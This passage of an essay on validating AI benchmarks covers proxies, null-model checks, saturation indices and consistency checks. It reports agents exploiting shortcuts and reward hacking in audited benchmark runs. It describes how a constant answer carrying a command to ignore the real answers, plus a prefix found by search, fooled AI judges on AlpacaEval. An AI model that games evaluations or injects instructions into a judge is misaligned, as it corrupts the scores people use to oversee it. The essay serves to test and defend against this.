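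Shao and colleagues applied the audit to 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks. They found exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science and in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. In the cases they could compare, the gap was between 0.45 and 1.00, so the shortcut accounted for a large part of the score or all of it. The two percentages don't describe agent benchmarks in general. A language model made the judgements, although it had to cite specific evidence from the records for each one, and the researchers' system then checked that evidence.

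### Conditions for trusting a proxy

These results suggest five conditions under which a higher score is good evidence of more capability. They concern how a proxy ranks systems, so a proxy that meets all five can still have a threshold that is too high or too low.

- **Range.** The systems resemble those on which someone checked the link between score and capability. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy's correlation relative to a base policy for this reason.
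- **Error tails.** Among the top scorers, high capability is a more likely explanation than a large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how this depends on the two tails, and the example by Kwa and colleagues shows that weak systems must not have much larger errors than strong ones.
- **Causal link.** A system needs the capability to get the score. The audit by Shao and colleagues tests this directly, and the agent that waits forever at an intermediate step shows what can happen otherwise.
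- **Pressure.** Developers and agents don't push the score far beyond the point where someone last compared it with the capability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee improvement only near the starting point, and Marklund and colleagues expect more capable agents to do more damage with the same objective.
- **Coverage.** The tasks include the aspects of the capability that matter most. The cleaning robot shows that a proxy can safely omit one room but not two, and the platform shows what an optimiser does to the attributes that its objective leaves out.

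## How can one check that a human-referenced benchmark is neither unreachable nor trivial?

Nobody can directly verify that a proxy meets the theoretical conditions for tracking a capability, but five practical checks catch many of the failures described so far. An invented benchmark shows how they work.

Suppose a team wants to know whether AI systems can interpret scientific results. The team gives a system a paper without its discussion section, and the system writes a new discussion of 1,000 tokens. A reference model trained on published papers then computes its loss on the new discussion, given the rest of the paper. Published discussions averaged 1.6 nats per token under this model, so the team counts any discussion with a loss of 1.6 or less as human-level.

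### Would people pass?

The team should first score new human work in the same way. It collects 100 papers that appeared after the reference model's training ended and scores their discussion sections. These average 2.4 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and none scores as low as the threshold of 1.6. The older discussions scored better only because the reference model had partly memorised them in training. A scientist who writes something new therefore cannot reach the threshold.

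The people who produce the human work must not have seen the answer key, but the clinicians who wrote DistressBench's reference replies had seen it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a simple check on 85 visual puzzles, some of which involve counting shapes or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1% under exact-match marking, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. The human scores show that the models did not fail because the puzzles were impossible, though three people are too few to establish a precise human level.

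### What does a system score if it does nothing?

The next check is to submit output from a deliberately empty or repetitive system. For the discussion benchmark, the team writes a program that repeats "More research is needed." If the first sentence averages 3 nats per token and every repetition averages 0.05, the average over 1,000 tokens is about 0.06 nats. The program passes on every paper without reading any of them, even though scientists cannot reach the same threshold.

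*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", programs that give the same answer to every question, on three benchmarks with a language model as the judge. On one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, a 2023 version of GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a reference model. Plain constant answers such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of comparisons. Another constant answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions and included a command to ignore the real answers, followed by a fake question with two empty answers. It won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length. Adding a prefix found by random search raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real system.

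The plain constants show that AlpacaEval was not trivially saturated from the start. It failed only under optimisation pressure, an adversarial Goodhart effect. A team that uses an AI judge therefore needs to test it with both a plain constant and one designed to fool it. Filtering out improbable text is not enough, because the handwritten constant had a lower perplexity than some ordinary answers. A judge that resists the handwritten constant can still be fooled. Two Llama 3 judges gave that constant less than 3%, but over 95% once the researchers had searched for a suitable prefix.

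That judge is now several generations old, so we can't infer from the 86.5% how easily a current one can be fooled. Many newer benchmarks grade what agents do, and systems that return nothing have exposed different faults in them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which includes requests to an airline that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, so a score of 35% on these tasks is not evidence of skill.

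Some teams now look for such faults before they release a benchmark. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) ran several agents on each new task, read the records of those runs, and redesigned tasks that had a shortcut or more than one reasonable answer. It also discarded any category in which every agent passed every task. This removes trivial tasks but lowers the benchmark's scores by design, so they understate how much of the original range of work the agents can do.

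### Moving the threshold, then changing the proxy

The team could exclude the loop by requiring a loss close to the human average, between 2.0 and 2.8 nats. About 95% of the fresh human discussions would then pass, and the loop would fail. But the team should also test an empty system that writes fluently, such as a program that submits the published discussion of another recent paper in the same field. Suppose these borrowed discussions average 2.6 nats, with the same standard deviation of 0.2. Then 84% of them pass, although the program has not read the paper it is supposed to discuss. Even the best single cut-off, 2.5 nats, would accept 31% of the borrowed discussions and reject 31% of the genuine ones.

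No threshold will fix this, because the loss depends mostly on how scientists write and only slightly on whether they have understood the results. The team therefore stops using likelihood and prepares two versions of the results of each of 400 experiments. In one, the data support the paper's main conclusion. In the other, the team has changed the data so that they don't, for example by making the control group improve as much as the treated group. The system discusses each version separately and must state whether the conclusion holds. It gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right.

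A program that always gives the same verdict now scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. Scientists who have never seen the papers score 80%. The new benchmark passes the first two checks, but it measures something narrower than the ability to write a discussion section.

### How high can a perfect system score?

Faulty pairs may account for some of the 20% that the scientists missed, so the team has to audit the answer key to estimate the highest attainable score. It should audit a random sample, since checking only the pairs that people or models fail would miss those where the key marks a wrong answer as correct. Suppose experts examine 100 pairs and find six in which the altered data still support the conclusion for a reason the team had overlooked. If correct answers are always marked wrong on such pairs, the maximum is about 94%. With a sample of 100, the true maximum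 could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 97%, so a pass mark of 95% might be unreachable.

Zhu and colleagues recommend two easier checks. The first is to run an oracle solver, a program that already has the solution and carries it out. If it doesn't get full marks, something is wrong with the task or the marking. However, like the original patches in SWE-bench, it can't show whether the marking rejects other good solutions. The second is to look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, those may have a shortcut.

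### Does the score still separate the best systems?

A benchmark can pass all these checks when it is new and stop distinguishing between leading systems later. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this in 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

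saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

The index is 1 if the five best models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high.

That count depends heavily on how one estimates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the five best systems on the discussion benchmark score between 84% and 90%. With 400 pairs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points and an index of 0.002, so the benchmark clearly separates first place from fifth. Taking the square root, which counts the 400 pairs as 20, gives a standard error of 10.6 points and an index of 0.73, which counts as high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues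 compared the two methods, the benchmarks ranked in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of highly saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, though this trend alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error for the same gap in scores.

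Several popular safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and those with private test sets were no less saturated than those with public ones. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues take this as a sign that expert design helps, but acknowledge that age differences between the groups make the cause uncertain.

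The index also doesn't test whether scores are near the maximum. Five models that all score 10% produce a high value, which the study calls stagnation if higher scores are still possible. New human attempts at the same tasks help to distinguish stagnation from scores near the maximum. If people score 96% where the models score 10%, the benchmark can still measure a lot of improvement.

### What would a pass or a failure show?

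Before testing any system, the team should use the numbers from the earlier checks to write down what it will conclude from each possible result. Otherwise the team can easily treat a pass as a breakthrough and then, once the test's weakness becomes obvious, say the result never meant much.

| Version of the benchmark | Scientists who pass | Empty systems that pass | Informative result |
|---|---|---|---|
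| Loss of 1.6 nats or less | 0% | 100% (loop) | Neither, as a sign of skill |
| Loss between 2.0 and 2.8 nats | 95% | 84% (borrowed discussion) | Failure, weakly |
| Both verdicts right on a pair | 80% | 25% (guessing) | Both |

With the range of losses, a scientist's discussion is only 1.13 times as likely to pass as a borrowed one (95 / 84), so a pass is almost worthless as evidence. A borrowed discussion is about three times as likely to fail (16 / 5). With the pairs, a scientist is about three times as likely as a guesser to succeed on each one, and over 400 pairs the evidence becomes overwhelming.

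The team should also limit what it claims from the scores. If a system solves 80% of the pairs, it judges whether data support a given conclusion about as well as these scientists do, but it may still be unable to propose a new explanation or notice which result matters most. A low score supports an equally narrow claim if the system writes thoughtful discussions but avoids clear verdicts.

### Who can write harder questions?

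Once systems solve nearly all the pairs, the team needs harder ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that very few people will be able to write them. They model how well a question distinguishes between the best systems as

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best systems, and z is the extent to which the question has leaked or developers have optimised for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches capability, so as systems improve, only the hardest questions remain informative. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing questions rises ever faster with difficulty, because few experts combine deep knowledge of their field with an understanding of how AI systems fail. It follows that each new generation of benchmarks costs more than the last. They also argue that private organisations will invest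 too little in benchmarks, since most of the benefit goes to others.

The evidence of scarcity is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. They earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the most difficult quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that the relevant skill is scarce, but it doesn't show that supply can't grow or that costs rise as steeply as the model assumes.

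A question can also be hard for AI without being hard for people. People solved the visual puzzles 96.1% of the time, far more often than models did, and counting loops takes no rare expertise. In the discussion benchmark, whoever wrote a pair knows the right verdict because they changed the data, so a system can score above the scientists and still be credited correctly. A shortage of experts is a more serious limit for questions that depend on professional judgement, such as how a court should apply an old doctrine to a new kind of case.

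Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing how they were made, who wrote them and how the organisers test for leaks. The saturation study's finding on private test sets is too weak to count against their recommendation.

### When no person can mark the answer

Formal proofs are the clearest case in which marking doesn't depend on human ability. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can trust the proof of a theorem that none of them could have proved. They still have to check that it is the right theorem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on logic problems that the models had to translate into formal statements. In the set-ups without a separate translation stage, 98% to 99% of GPT-5's output compiled. On one of the two problem sets, the models' answers were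 right only 70% to 72% of the time in the basic set-up. They often answered "uncertain", but when they answered true or false they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Neither compiling nor a correct answer proves that the formal statement matches the original problem, and a model can give a valid proof of a slightly different statement. A proof checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving.

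Outside mathematics, one can sometimes check outcomes instead. For the discussion benchmark, systems could predict the result of a follow-up experiment, which the team would then run. This is slow, and a sound interpretation may still lead to a wrong prediction when the result is due to chance. In software, outcome checks are faster but can be incomplete. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench, which tests generated code on random inputs, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because the inputs missed errors.

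Consistency checks can expose errors even when the outcome is unknown, by finding answers that can't all be right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling. Rotating or mirroring such a board makes no difference to the game, but in 0.6% of cases it changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In each of these cases at least one evaluation must be wrong, and even a beginner can see this without knowing which. The same method worked on language models. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

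A system can be consistent and wrong, so passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined whether consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both parties for 40 cents each. At least one bet will pay a dollar, so the trader is certain to make at least 20 cents.

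Across the forecasters tested, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error varied greatly between checks. It was 0.92 for the check on conditional probabilities, using questions from prediction markets. For the check comparing a question with its negation, using questions drawn from news articles, it was −0.36, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

The choice of check matters, as a forecaster that always answers 50% shows. It passes three checks, including the negation check, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%. But it fails the conditional check, which requires the probability that two events both happen to equal the probability of the first times that of the second given the first, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies. It improved on the checks used for the corrections,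 but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy, and they warn that training on consistency could lead to a Goodhart effect. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which ten models evaluate their own output. A model would pass these tests if it had the same misconception when producing the output and when evaluating it.

Head-to-head comparison needs no human standard. Two chess programs can play each other at any level of skill, and the rules determine who wins. As Fluri and colleagues point out, such results measure a program's overall strength but don't identify which moves were mistakes. Leela, for example, plays at a superhuman level despite making contradictory evaluations. The winner may also be only slightly better than the loser at something neither does well.

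Most work has no clear rule for deciding who won, as chess does with checkmate, so a comparison needs a judge. The team could ask scientists to choose between two systems' discussions of the same results. Their choices would take account of originality and emphasis, which the verdicts on pairs do not. But if both systems understand the results better than the scientists do, the scientists may prefer the discussion that is easier to follow. Replacing the scientists with an AI judge would bring back the problem of null models.
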